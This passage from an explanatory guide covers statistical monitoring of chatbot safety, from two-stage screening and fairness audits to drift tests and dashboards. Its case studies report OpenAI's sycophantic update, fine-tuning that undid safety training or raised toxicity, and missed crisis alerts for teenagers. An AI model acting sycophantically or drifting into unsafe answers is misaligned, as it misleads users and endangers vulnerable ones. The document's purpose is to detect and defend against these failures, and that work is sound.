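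Adding new data to the old doesn't remove the bias. Suppose the team grades another 2,000 conversations from each flagged cell and tests all 4,000 together at the 5% level, where an alert requires at least 29 failures. About 53% of the healthy flagged cells will reach 29, because they already have 18 or more from the old data. If the team tests only the new conversations, 4.9% of the healthy flagged cells will trigger an alert. An e-process can keep its earlier evidence, because a target such as $20,000 already allows for picking the worst of 1,000 cells.

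### Screening, then confirming

If a second test will remove most of the false alarms, the first can afford to be lenient. Suppose 18 failures in 2,000 conversations makes a cell a suspect, and the team then grades 4,000 fresh conversations from each suspect and raises an alert at 32 failures:

| | Healthy cells | Bad cells |
|---|---|---|
| In the grid | 980 | 20 |
| Pass screening (18 or more in 2,000) | 14 | 14 |
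| Confirmed (32 or more in 4,000 fresh) | 0.1 | 13 |

A healthy cell has a 1.4% chance of being flagged by the screening test and, if flagged, a 0.8% chance of being confirmed as bad. For a bad cell, the chances are 70% and 91%. Bonferroni's method, applied once to the first week's counts, finds only about three of the 20 bad cells. It gives 0.05 false alarms a week, compared with 0.1 for the two-stage method, but allowing for this hardly changes the comparison. If the team requires 34 failures for confirmation, the two-stage method gives 0.04 false alarms a week and still finds about 12 bad cells.

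Part of the improvement comes from having more data. If the team graded 6,000 conversations in every cell and applied Bonferroni's method once, it would find 15 or 16 of the bad cells. Testing in two stages limits the extra grading to suspect cells, where it is likely to matter. If checking one conversation for one behavior counts as one label, the grid uses 2 million labels a week. Confirming 28 suspect cells takes another 112,000, while grading 4,000 more conversations in every cell would take another 4 million.

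The screening threshold determines the cost:

| Screen at | Suspects | Extra labels | False alerts | Bad cells found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 failures | 152 | 606,000 | 1.1 | 17 |
| 16 failures | 65 | 259,000 | 0.4 | 15 |
| 18 failures | 28 | 112,000 | 0.1 | 13 |
| 20 failures | 14 | 56,000 | 0.03 | 10 |

The design also takes time. At the usual pace, grading 4,000 fresh conversations takes two weeks. During that wait, each bad cell produces about 20 extra failures in the graded sample alone. If the segment has more traffic than the team normally grades, grading a larger sample can shorten the wait to a few days. Bad cells that miss the screening threshold can still be flagged the following week, and a cell with a doubled rate has a 91% chance of reaching 18 at least once in two weeks.

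Fresh conversations don't correct a grader that keeps making the same mistake, so the gamer's combat statistics would pass both stages. People should therefore read the conversations that the grader marks as failures in the second stage, about 840 for the 28 suspects. The fresh sample should also leave out users who appeared in the first sample, or the same heavy user could trigger both tests.

### Sending matched requests

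Some segments can't supply enough fresh conversations quickly. Icelandic speakers have 60 a week, so collecting 4,000 would take 67 weeks. The PRAISE-2 investigators had to wait years, but the team can write Icelandic requests and send them to the chatbot the same afternoon.

The team can also send each request in two versions that differ only in the user's apparent group, so a difference in case mix can't explain a difference in the answers. Choosing requests that often cause trouble greatly reduces the number needed. Detecting a difference between failure rates of 0.5% and 1% with 80% power takes about 3,700 requests in each version, while detecting one between 10% and 20% takes about 155. The test shows whether the group matters on those requests, but it doesn't measure the failure rate in ordinary traffic.

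Regression to the mean can distort this test as well, so both versions of each request need fresh answers. Suppose the team collects 18 German requests that failed, translates them into English and finds that only five of the English versions fail. If each request has a 30% chance of failing on any attempt in either language, sending the German versions again would also produce about five failures. Without those fresh German answers, the team could mistake the drop from 18 to five for a fault specific to German.

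### Changing only the user's name

OpenAI ran an early large test of this kind on its models from 2024 and earlier. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) took 1.1 million real English requests to ChatGPT and generated new answers as if the user had a different name. It used only the first message of each conversation, because a different answer might have changed what the user wrote next.

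A second model, GPT-4o, compared pairs of answers and judged whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype. At first, Eloundou and colleagues told this grader which group had received each answer, and it labeled almost any difference a stereotype, often even when they swapped the groups. Hiding the groups and having the grader guess which group each answer belonged to reduced the problem.

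Eloundou and colleagues also had to allow for chance, because ChatGPT can give different answers to the same request. Suppose it suggests teaching projects half the time and engineering projects the other half, whatever the user's name. In 25% of pairs, the woman will get teaching and the man engineering, and in another 25%, the reverse. They therefore subtracted the second rate from the first, which gives zero when the name has no effect.

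The net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% in random conversations. It was highest in open-ended tasks, exceeding 2% when users asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model tested, for a story. The newer models stayed below 1% on every task. Answers did not differ significantly in quality between male and female users, or between users with names typical of different races. The grader's ratings of gender stereotypes correlated strongly with human ratings (0.86), but the correlation was only 0.34 for stereotypes about Hispanic users, so the racial results are less reliable.

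Stereotype rates were also about twice as high when the user's name was in ChatGPT's memory as when it was in the custom instructions.

### Different signals, different conclusions

Later studies show that this sensitivity goes much further. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to three models, including GPT-5.2. The correct advice never depended on the user's race or gender. The researchers signaled race in four ways: a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation with a real person from the group, or an explicit statement such as "User is a Black male."

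For each request, they measured how much each signal changed the answer. Changes caused by the same type of signal for Black and white users had a correlation of about 0.98, while changes caused by different signals for the same group had a correlation of only 0.66. The choice of signal therefore affected the answers more than the choice of group did.

The choice of signal also affected the direction of the apparent bias. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, results favored Black users with at least one signal and white users with another, by margins too large to put down to chance. An auditor who used only one signal would have disagreed with the majority of signals about the direction of racial bias 32% of the time.

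One reason is that models often don't recognize the group. When asked to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99% of the time if the request stated their race, but only 10% of the time if the request was in African American English. The wording of a dialect can still change the answer. OLMo 2, a small open model, never guessed from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect changed its advice more than it changed the other models' advice.

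A signal of the user's group can also introduce unrelated differences between requests. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two small models to complete sentences on sensitive subjects. One of them, Gemma 3, was 7.5 percentage points more likely to avoid the task when the request began by saying that the user was a Black man than when it said he was white. Those two requests differed in only one word, so the comparison largely avoids this problem.

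Haq and Saldías also conclude that writing in dialect bypasses the model's safety filters, but the evidence for this is weaker. Only 38 of the 1,743 failures to complete the task were policy refusals. The rest were evasive replies, such as asking for the full prompt. Each version of the request covered about 2,200 tasks:

| Version of the request | Evasive replies |
|---|---|
| Says the user is Black | 630 |
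| Says the user is white or Singaporean | 848 (two versions combined) |
| African American English, no stated identity | 116 |
| Standard English, no stated identity | 95 |
| Singaporean English, no stated identity | 16 |

African American English produced slightly more evasive replies than standard English. Most of the difference came from adding an introduction of any kind.

Dialect seems to reduce accuracy. According to *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025), models answered fewer multiple-choice questions correctly, on average, in other English dialects than in standard English. Among questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English, accuracy on one test fell by 7 to 20 percentage points in Singaporean and African American English. Counting only those questions probably inflates the drop. Some of the original correct answers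 were lucky guesses, so any rewording that changed a few answers at random would also lower the score.

### What simulated users leave out

A team usually has to invent its test users, and a language model often writes their messages. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that models make grammatical errors and reinforce stereotypes when they imitate this dialect. Tonneau and colleagues had a native speaker review their translated requests. Haq and Saldías, however, used a single sentence to represent each dialect and acknowledge that it may not capture how native speakers write.

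Tests that use artificial dialect can make a chatbot look fairer than it is. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that most tests convert standard English into the dialect, which loses some of the real dialect's features and underestimates the dialect's effects. The paper instead starts from text that speakers of the dialect wrote. In one example, taken from a tweet, five of six models were more likely to continue in standard English.

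Even a perfect imitation of a group's language wouldn't reproduce what its members ask about, how they respond to a bad answer, or whether they keep talking for hours. Eloundou and colleagues point out that changing names can't detect bias that arises from different writing styles or topics. The extra flags for reclaimed slurs in the hate-speech tests are an example of such bias.

A difference between matched requests is therefore good evidence that the signal affects the chatbot, but finding no difference doesn't rule out a failure in the suspect cell. The team should ideally test real requests from the affected segment, if privacy rules allow it, and have a native speaker prepare the matched versions. It should also try several signals and report each result separately, as Tonneau and colleagues recommend.

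### Comparing the current model with an earlier one

If an alert follows an update, the team can send the same requests to the old and new models and compare their responses. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) turns this comparison into a betting test that the team can stop at any time.

Both models answer each prompt, and a grader gives each answer a score from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network, φ, converts each score into a number between −½ and ½. The gambler's money is then multiplied by

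(1 + φ(old model's score) − φ(new model's score)) / e^ε

where ε is the tolerance, which serves as the margin. The network learns from earlier prompts which scores have become more common, but it never sees the current pair before betting on it.

Suppose ε is zero and the network has learned to convert low toxicity scores to 0.2 and high ones to −0.2. If the old model's answer scores low and the new one's scores high, the money is multiplied by 1.4. If the scores are reversed, it is multiplied by 0.6, and if both answers score the same, it doesn't change. When the models behave identically, gains and losses are equally likely, so the game is fair.

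When the tolerance ε is positive, the null hypothesis is that no permitted network can detect an average gap of more than ε between the models. Under this hypothesis, the average multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which is never above 1. The money is therefore an e-process, so the usual $20 target applies.

Richter and colleagues tested this on three small open models. They trained each one on harmful answers to undo its safety training and saved ten versions during this training. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama 3 versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time. When they compared each original model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%. Repeating an ordinary test gave false alarms in 8.3% of runs for two of the models, but two runs out of 24 are too few to show that the betting test is better.

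They chose a tolerance by measuring how much the scores moved after a change they considered acceptable. For toxicity, they changed the settings that control the randomness of Llama 3's answers, which gave a tolerance (ε) of 0.0038. They then trained five versions of Llama 3 on unrelated tasks, such as mathematics or rewriting questions. All five became more toxic, and the test consistently detected the change in each. One became more toxic than a version trained specifically to refuse less.

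For translation, the tolerance was the size of the change caused by adding a few examples to the prompt. The test compared Llama 3 with Aya, a multilingual model of similar size, and nearly always detected a difference within 100 prompts. Aya was much better at translation, so the alert was for an improvement. With larger versions of both models, adding examples raised Llama's translation score almost as much as switching to Aya did. The tolerance was therefore much larger, and the test found no significant difference in up to 600 prompts.

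These results show that the tolerance matters a great deal, but an ε of 0.0038 is hard to interpret, unlike a margin of 0.25 percentage points. In one check, the estimated distance between two models was still growing when Richter and colleagues ran out of prompts.

Toxicity scores and translation quality can change in almost every answer, which is why hundreds of prompts were enough. Rare failures take more prompts to detect. If an update doubles the failure rate from 0.5% to 1%, even a test with ideal bets and no tolerance would need about 3,500 prompts. For prompts whose failure rate rises from 10% to 20%, about 150 would be enough. Richter and colleagues warn that the test can miss faults that appear only in very specific circumstances, such as when a prompt contains a hidden trigger phrase.

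### Detecting silent changes in a model

Both confirmation and comparison assume that the team knows which model it is testing. A company that builds on another developer's model may not know, because the provider can change the model without notice. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheap way to detect such changes. The method monitors an endpoint, the address to which software sends requests for a model, using only the first token (a word or word fragment) of each answer.

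At a temperature of zero, the setting with the least randomness, a model should always choose its most likely next token. But for some prompts, two tokens are almost equally likely, and tiny variations in the computation determine which one the model outputs. A small change to the model can widen the gap between them enough that it always outputs the same one. Chauvin and colleagues find such prompts by sending very short prompts three times each and keeping those that produce different answers. They record 50 answers to each of five prompts, then regularly collect three more answers to each.

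A single prompt would be an unreliable alarm because, if two tokens are equally likely, three answers in a row will match by chance a quarter of the time. The method therefore averages the differences over all five prompts. In the live test, Chauvin and colleagues counted only shifts that lasted at least four days.

Monitoring 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days detected eight lasting changes. The provider's public log confirmed that one was the replacement of a Mistral model with an entirely different one. The other seven may be real, but nobody has confirmed them. Hourly monitoring would cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year. The method wouldn't work on about a fifth of the 131 endpoints in a larger survey, because they had no suitable prompts.

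*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends the same prompts to every endpoint, using about 800 short requests per check. The answers form a fingerprint, which the system compares with a baseline, and it combines the evidence over time using e-values. In controlled tests, it detected a new model, a new version and a compressed copy at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a small change in temperature. It raised no false alarms, though every comparison uses the same baseline, so an unusual baseline could make all the later fingerprints look different.

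A fingerprint can change without the model becoming less safe. One company confirmed that an alert coincided with a switch to different hardware after a machine failed. At another company, nearly every check triggered an alert. But if the fingerprint changes while the team is collecting fresh conversations, the second sample may come from a different model than the one that triggered the alert. The team should then analyze the conversations from before and after the change separately.

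## Running a safety dashboard

Once fresh data have confirmed a failure, someone has to fix it. The team also has to decide which failures to look for, how many false alarms it can handle and how quickly to respond. It should do so before the data arrive, because people who have already seen a red cell may be tempted to move the threshold.

### A written plan

The plan begins with a list of segments and behaviors. For each pairing of a segment with a behavior, the team writes down whether it will compare the result with a fixed limit, other groups or an earlier period, and what margin it will tolerate.

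A behavior that isn't on the dashboard's list can't trigger an alert. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI didn't see how widespread disturbing conversations had become. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Searches for new topics and user complaints can suggest behaviors to add to the list.

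Each behavior also needs a severity tier, which determines how much evidence the team requires and how fast it must act. One possible plan looks like this:

| | Wrongful refusals | Dangerous medical advice | Encouraging self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | 18 failures in 2,000 | 14 failures in 2,000 | Any flagged conversation |
| Confirmation | 32 failures in 4,000 fresh conversations | A clinician reads the failures, then a fresh sample | A trained reviewer reads the conversation |
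| Owner | Product engineer | Medical safety lead | Crisis response lead |
| Deadline for a decision | Three weeks | Two days | One hour |

The error budget is the number of false alarms the team allows at each step. Screening the whole grid at 18 failures and confirming at 32 produces about one false alarm every ten weeks. Lowering the screening threshold to 14 for the 40 medical cells flags about five healthy cells a week, which a clinician can probably handle. An automatic shutdown needs a much smaller budget, so the e-process with a $20,000 target would suit it.

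The owner should be one person with the authority to roll back an update, with a deputy for nights and holidays. If the deadline passes without a decision, the alert goes to someone more senior. The owner also records how each alert turned out. After a few months, these records give a better estimate of how many cells are failing than the guess of 20 in 1,000, as long as the team also checks some green cells at random.

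### Setting thresholds from costs

The usual 5% threshold is only a convention. A team can instead choose a threshold by comparing the costs of the two possible mistakes.

Let p be the probability that a cell is really failing, C the cost of a false alarm and L the loss from missing a real failure. An alert has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, because the money is wasted only if the cell is healthy. Staying silent has an expected cost of p × L. The alert is the cheaper choice when

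(1 − p) × C < p × L, which means p > C / (C + L)

L is the harm that a response would prevent, minus the cost of the response. It should include only harm that would occur before the next test, since a cell that the team misses this week gets another test next week.

For example, suppose the wrongful refusal rate doubles in a segment with 200,000 conversations a week, producing 1,000 extra refusals. The company values the harm at $1.50 per refusal, or $1,500 in total, and investigating and fixing the problem costs $1,000. Then C is $1,000, L is $500 and the threshold is 1,000 / 1,500, or 67%. If 20 of the 1,000 cells are failing, a cell with 21 failures in 2,000 conversations has a 66% chance of being one of them, and a cell with 22 has a 79% chance. The team should therefore investigate once a cell reaches 22 failures.

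Cheaper responses justify lower thresholds. If grading a fresh sample costs $100, the same formula gives a threshold of 7%, which a cell reaches at 17 failures. The true threshold is a little higher because a fresh sample prevents harm only if a repair follows, so screening at 18 failures is reasonable. A rollback that costs $50,000 is never worthwhile for one cell's refusals. But an update that doubled refusals in all 40 segments would cause $60,000 of harm a week, so a rollback is worthwhile once the team is 83% sure that this has happened.

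A 67% threshold also means that, on average, no more than a third of alerts are false. But the number of failures needed to reach the threshold depends on how many cells are failing. If only two of the 1,000 cells are failing, a cell needs 25 failures instead of 22.

The formula requires only a ratio, so the team doesn't have to put a price on encouraging self-harm, which many people would refuse to do. If the team would accept k false alarms to avoid missing one failing cell, the threshold is 1 / (1 + k). With k at 999, the team should act whenever the probability that a cell is failing is above 0.1%.

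Suppose the chatbot normally encourages self-harm in one in 20,000 conversations, and ten times as often in a failing cell. A weekly sample of 2,000 conversations then averages 0.1 cases in a healthy cell and one in a failing cell. A single case raises the probability of failure from 2% to about 8%, far above the threshold. But a cell with no cases still has a 0.8% chance of failing, which is also above it. By this standard, the team should investigate all 40 self-harm cells every week, whatever the counts, because a sample this small can't bring the probability below the threshold. It makes more sense to run a classifier on all the traffic, or to send the chatbot test requests, than to wait for the weekly sample to reach significance.

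### Should people review every grave case?

One view is that reviewers should read conversations with serious failures even when the failure rate in that segment is normal. A conversation in which a chatbot encourages self-harm is a harm in itself, and the user may still be in danger. Significance tests don't help in deciding whether to read a particular conversation, because they only test whether a rate has changed.

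Others argue that reviewers who have to read every flagged conversation will miss the cases that matter. Suppose a classifier checks 8 million conversations a week and catches all 400 in which the chatbot encourages self-harm. If it also wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones, reviewers receive about 40,400 conversations, of which 1% are real cases. At ten minutes each, reading them would take nearly 170 full-time reviewers.

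Hospitals have long experience with false alarms. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded the alarms from bedside monitors in five intensive care units for 31 days. The monitors of 461 patients produced more than 2.5 million alarms, about 380,000 of them audible, or 187 per bed per day. The researchers checked 12,671 irregular-heartbeat alarms and found that 89% were false.

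Staff who hear many useless alarms may respond more slowly to the rest. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses for *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital*. About 87% of alarms in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward required no action. Nurses took longer to respond to an alarm when they had received more of these in the previous two hours. Nurses with many alarms may have been busier, so the study doesn't prove that these alarms caused the delay. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, received reports of 98 alarm-related incidents between 2009 and mid-2012, and 80 of them ended in death.

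Fewer alarms can be an improvement. *Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units* (Whalen, Covelle and colleagues, 2014) describes a pilot at Boston Medical Center that changed the default heart-rate limits and eliminated alarms that staff routinely ignored. These changes reduced audible alarms from 87,823 a week to 9,967. The hospital reported no resulting harm to patients, although a short pilot could easily miss rare harm.

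AI companies also seem to be short of reviewers. When OpenAI detects that a user is planning to hurt other people, a "small team" reviews the conversation and can ban the account, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that faces millions of messages and cannot keep up.

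The company does pay for human reading on a larger scale. Hundreds of contractors reportedly read real ChatGPT conversations (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). But *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports from leaked documents that their job is to improve the models, and that the chats can include sensitive personal information. Reviewing every flagged conversation would therefore reduce some users' privacy and cost the company money.

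A review team becomes slow well before it runs out of time. If alerts arrive at random and one reviewer handles them, the average wait is roughly

average wait = average review time × u / (1 − u)

where u is the share of the reviewer's time that reviews take up. With ten-minute reviews, the wait is 40 minutes when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time and more than three hours at 95%. Above 100%, the backlog grows without limit. Larger teams can run closer to capacity, but they have the same problem near 100%. A team that promises a response within an hour therefore needs spare reviewers on an ordinary day.

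The first view is more persuasive about what deserves reading, and the second about what happens when reviewers have too much to read. A second automatic check is a better way to reduce the load than a significance test, which would ignore every case in a segment whose rate looked normal. Suppose the check removes 95% of the false flags and keeps 90% of the real cases. Reviewers would then read about 2,360 conversations a week, which takes ten people instead of 170, and 15% of those conversations would be real cases. The check would also discard 40 real cases a week, so the team should read a random sample of what it discards.

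Language models can also save reviewers time. OpenAI has AI graders look for misbehavior across millions of conversations in several languages. The graders explain what went wrong, quote the evidence and describe the apparent effect on the user, so a human reviewer could start from the relevant passage.

### The update that users liked

OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 got through several kinds of testing. OpenAI had tested the update's components separately, and each looked beneficial. One component trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the training signal that had limited sycophancy.

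The combined update generally did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy that could show whether they were right. It released the update because the users had liked it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call."

A written list of behaviors to check would have helped if it had included sycophancy, which OpenAI's own rules for its models already discouraged. The testers' doubts could then have prompted a targeted comparison of the old and new models. If the update had raised the rate of flattering answers from 10% to 20% on suitable requests, testing about 155 requests per model would probably have revealed the increase. Running this comparison is better than letting any tester's unease block a launch, which would cause many false alarms.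 An owner with the power to delay the release would also have needed a rule for cases where the metrics looked good but experts had doubts.

Better statistics on the existing measurements would not have helped. People often like flattery, so a larger user test would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. Breaking the results down by segment would have added little, since the fault seemed to affect everyone. A weekly dashboard wouldn't have sped up the response after launch either. The rollout finished on a Friday, and by Sunday night OpenAI had changed the model's instructions to reduce the problem.

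OpenAI has since said that it will treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and user tests look good.

### Bugs that affected some requests

In August 2025, Claude users began complaining about poor answers. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three overlapping bugs. The first, which began on August 5, sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic greatly increased the share of misrouted requests, which peaked at 16% on August 31.

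The misrouting was very uneven. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server. On Amazon's cloud service, the peak was 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's it was below 0.0004%. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people had a much worse experience than others. The second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. With the third, the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

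Segmenting by server would have made the first bug easier to find. Suppose the normal failure rate is 0.5%, misrouted requests fail 5% of the time, and 0.8% of requests are misrouted. The overall rate then rises only to 0.536%, and detecting that increase with 80% power would take about 250,000 conversations. With a separate dashboard cell for each combination of server type and request type, about 60 misrouted conversations would be enough. Segmenting by language or age would have helped little, because the bug would have been spread across most of those segments.

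A log of system changes beside the running totals would also have helped. Complaints jumped on August 29, but Anthropic had no clear way to connect online reports with recent changes and didn't at first see the link to the traffic change.

Confirming alerts by resending failed requests might have made things worse, because an engineer would probably have reached a healthy server, received a good answer and dismissed the alert. Fresh tests need to follow the same route as the original request. Thresholds can't make up for a poor measurement, either. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Anthropic explains that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation," partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. In its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025),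 Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs.

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing on the systems that serve real users, but those steps didn't prevent the Claude Code problems of spring 2026. Anthropic found the early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and its tests didn't reproduce the faults at first. One of the three changes behind the problems, an instruction to keep answers short, had passed several weeks of internal testing. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in quality. If that meant a fall from 80% to 77% of tasks completed, a team would need about 2,300 tasks per version to detect it reliably. The remedy in this case is a larger test before release and a gradual rollout, and Anthropic has since adopted both for changes of this kind.

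### Parental alerts that never arrived

OpenAI lets parents link their accounts to their teenagers' and promises to notify them when it detects signs of serious risk, such as suicidal thoughts. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested this in 2026, and its research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, published the results in *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Testers posing as teenagers in crisis used more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's, and talked to ChatGPT for between five minutes and an hour. They disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating from the first few exchanges, but no parent account received an alert.

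Alerts did arrive in a longer series of tests:

| Test account | Prompts | Prompts that warranted crisis resources | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new teen mode | 990 | 541 | 2, after three hours and three days |
| After the new teen mode | 450 | 251 | 2, each within the hour |

OpenAI disputes the findings, telling ABC News that most of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were active (*Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026). According to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), OpenAI checks parents' identities before linking accounts, which can take several hours, and has committed to sending alerts within an hour after that. The Institute replied that some of its accounts had been linked for more than three hours, and it stands by its conclusions. Common Sense Media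 receives funding from OpenAI, though the Institute says it has full editorial independence.

The upper limit on the chance of an alert depends heavily on how many accounts had working links. If 12 accounts could send alerts and none did, the 95% upper limit is 22%. If only six could, it is 39%, and if only two could, it is 78%. The two alerts in 450 prompts don't show that the system caught 0.4% of emergencies, because all 450 prompts came from one account and covered many conditions, some of which aren't supposed to trigger an alert.

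The Institute concludes that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is. Its evidence can't establish this, because the accounts that produced alerts were also paid accounts that testers had used for weeks, while those that produced none were new and free. A better test would use the same script on accounts of the same type, all linked for at least a week, half of them with a history of sensitive conversations.

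A named owner and a deadline would have helped more than any other part of the procedure. The owner could have run a scripted crisis conversation on a test account every day and measured how long the alert took to reach the parent's phone. A test on a newly linked account would have exposed the delay before any family relied on the feature. OpenAI could also have told parents that alerts weren't active yet. After the Institute's tests, it updated its help page to mention the three-hour wait.

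Grading conversations would not have revealed the problem, because ChatGPT can give a good answer while the alert fails to go out. Averages can also miss failures. In its reply to the report, OpenAI said it had shown crisis hotlines to users under 18 more often during the test period (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). ChatGPT may have recognized more emergencies, or more teenagers may have been having them. The increase doesn't answer the Institute's separate finding that ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of the referrals psychiatrists had judged necessary. To check that finding, OpenAI would need experts to label a random sample of teenagers' conversations.

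### What the display should show

A grid of red and green squares hides most of what a reviewer needs to know. A more useful display might look like this:

| Cell | Failures | 95% interval | Shrunken estimate | Time since last reset | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German speakers, wrongful refusals | 22 in 2,000 | 0.7% to 1.7% | 1.0% | 31 weeks | Red: fresh sample due Thursday |
| Portuguese speakers, wrongful refusals | 9 in 2,000 | 0.2% to 0.9% | 0.5% | 31 weeks | Green |
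| Korean speakers, wrongful refusals | 15 in 2,000 | 0.4% to 1.2% | 0.7% | 3 weeks | Gray |
| Icelandic speakers, wrongful refusals | 0 in 60 | 0% to 6.0% | 0.4% | 31 weeks | Gray: too small to judge |

The time since the last reset shows how much evidence the running total contains. Three weeks after a reset, a low total is only weak evidence that a slow increase has not begun.

A cell should turn green only when the data rule out an unacceptable failure rate, not just because no alert has gone off. If the limit is 1%, a cell with 2,000 conversations can turn green with up to 12 failures, and a healthy cell stays within that number in about 79% of weeks. A cell with no failures needs 299 conversations to turn green. The Icelandic cell therefore stays gray for at least five weeks, so the team can see that it knows very little about those users.

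The display should also mark the dates of model updates, changes to the grader and major news stories, since any of these can shift the counts. Sorting cells by the probability of failure times the harm it would cause puts a possible self-harm problem above a definite but minor rise in refusals. A list of overdue alerts belongs at the top of the page, so managers can see whether reviewers are falling behind.

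### What EU law requires

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to write a plan for monitoring them after release and to collect and analyze performance data throughout their life. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for most stand-alone systems, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

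A general-purpose chatbot usually isn't a high-risk system under the Act, but developers of the most powerful models have separate duties under Article 55, which took effect in August 2025. They must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act doesn't specify which user groups to check, what failure rate is acceptable or which statistical test to use.

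A voluntary code of practice signed by OpenAI and Anthropic gives developers 10 days to file a first report after learning that their model was involved in someone's death, and 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. Confirming an alert with 4,000 fresh conversations takes two weeks in a typical cell, so a developer may have to report a death before it knows whether the failure rate has risen.
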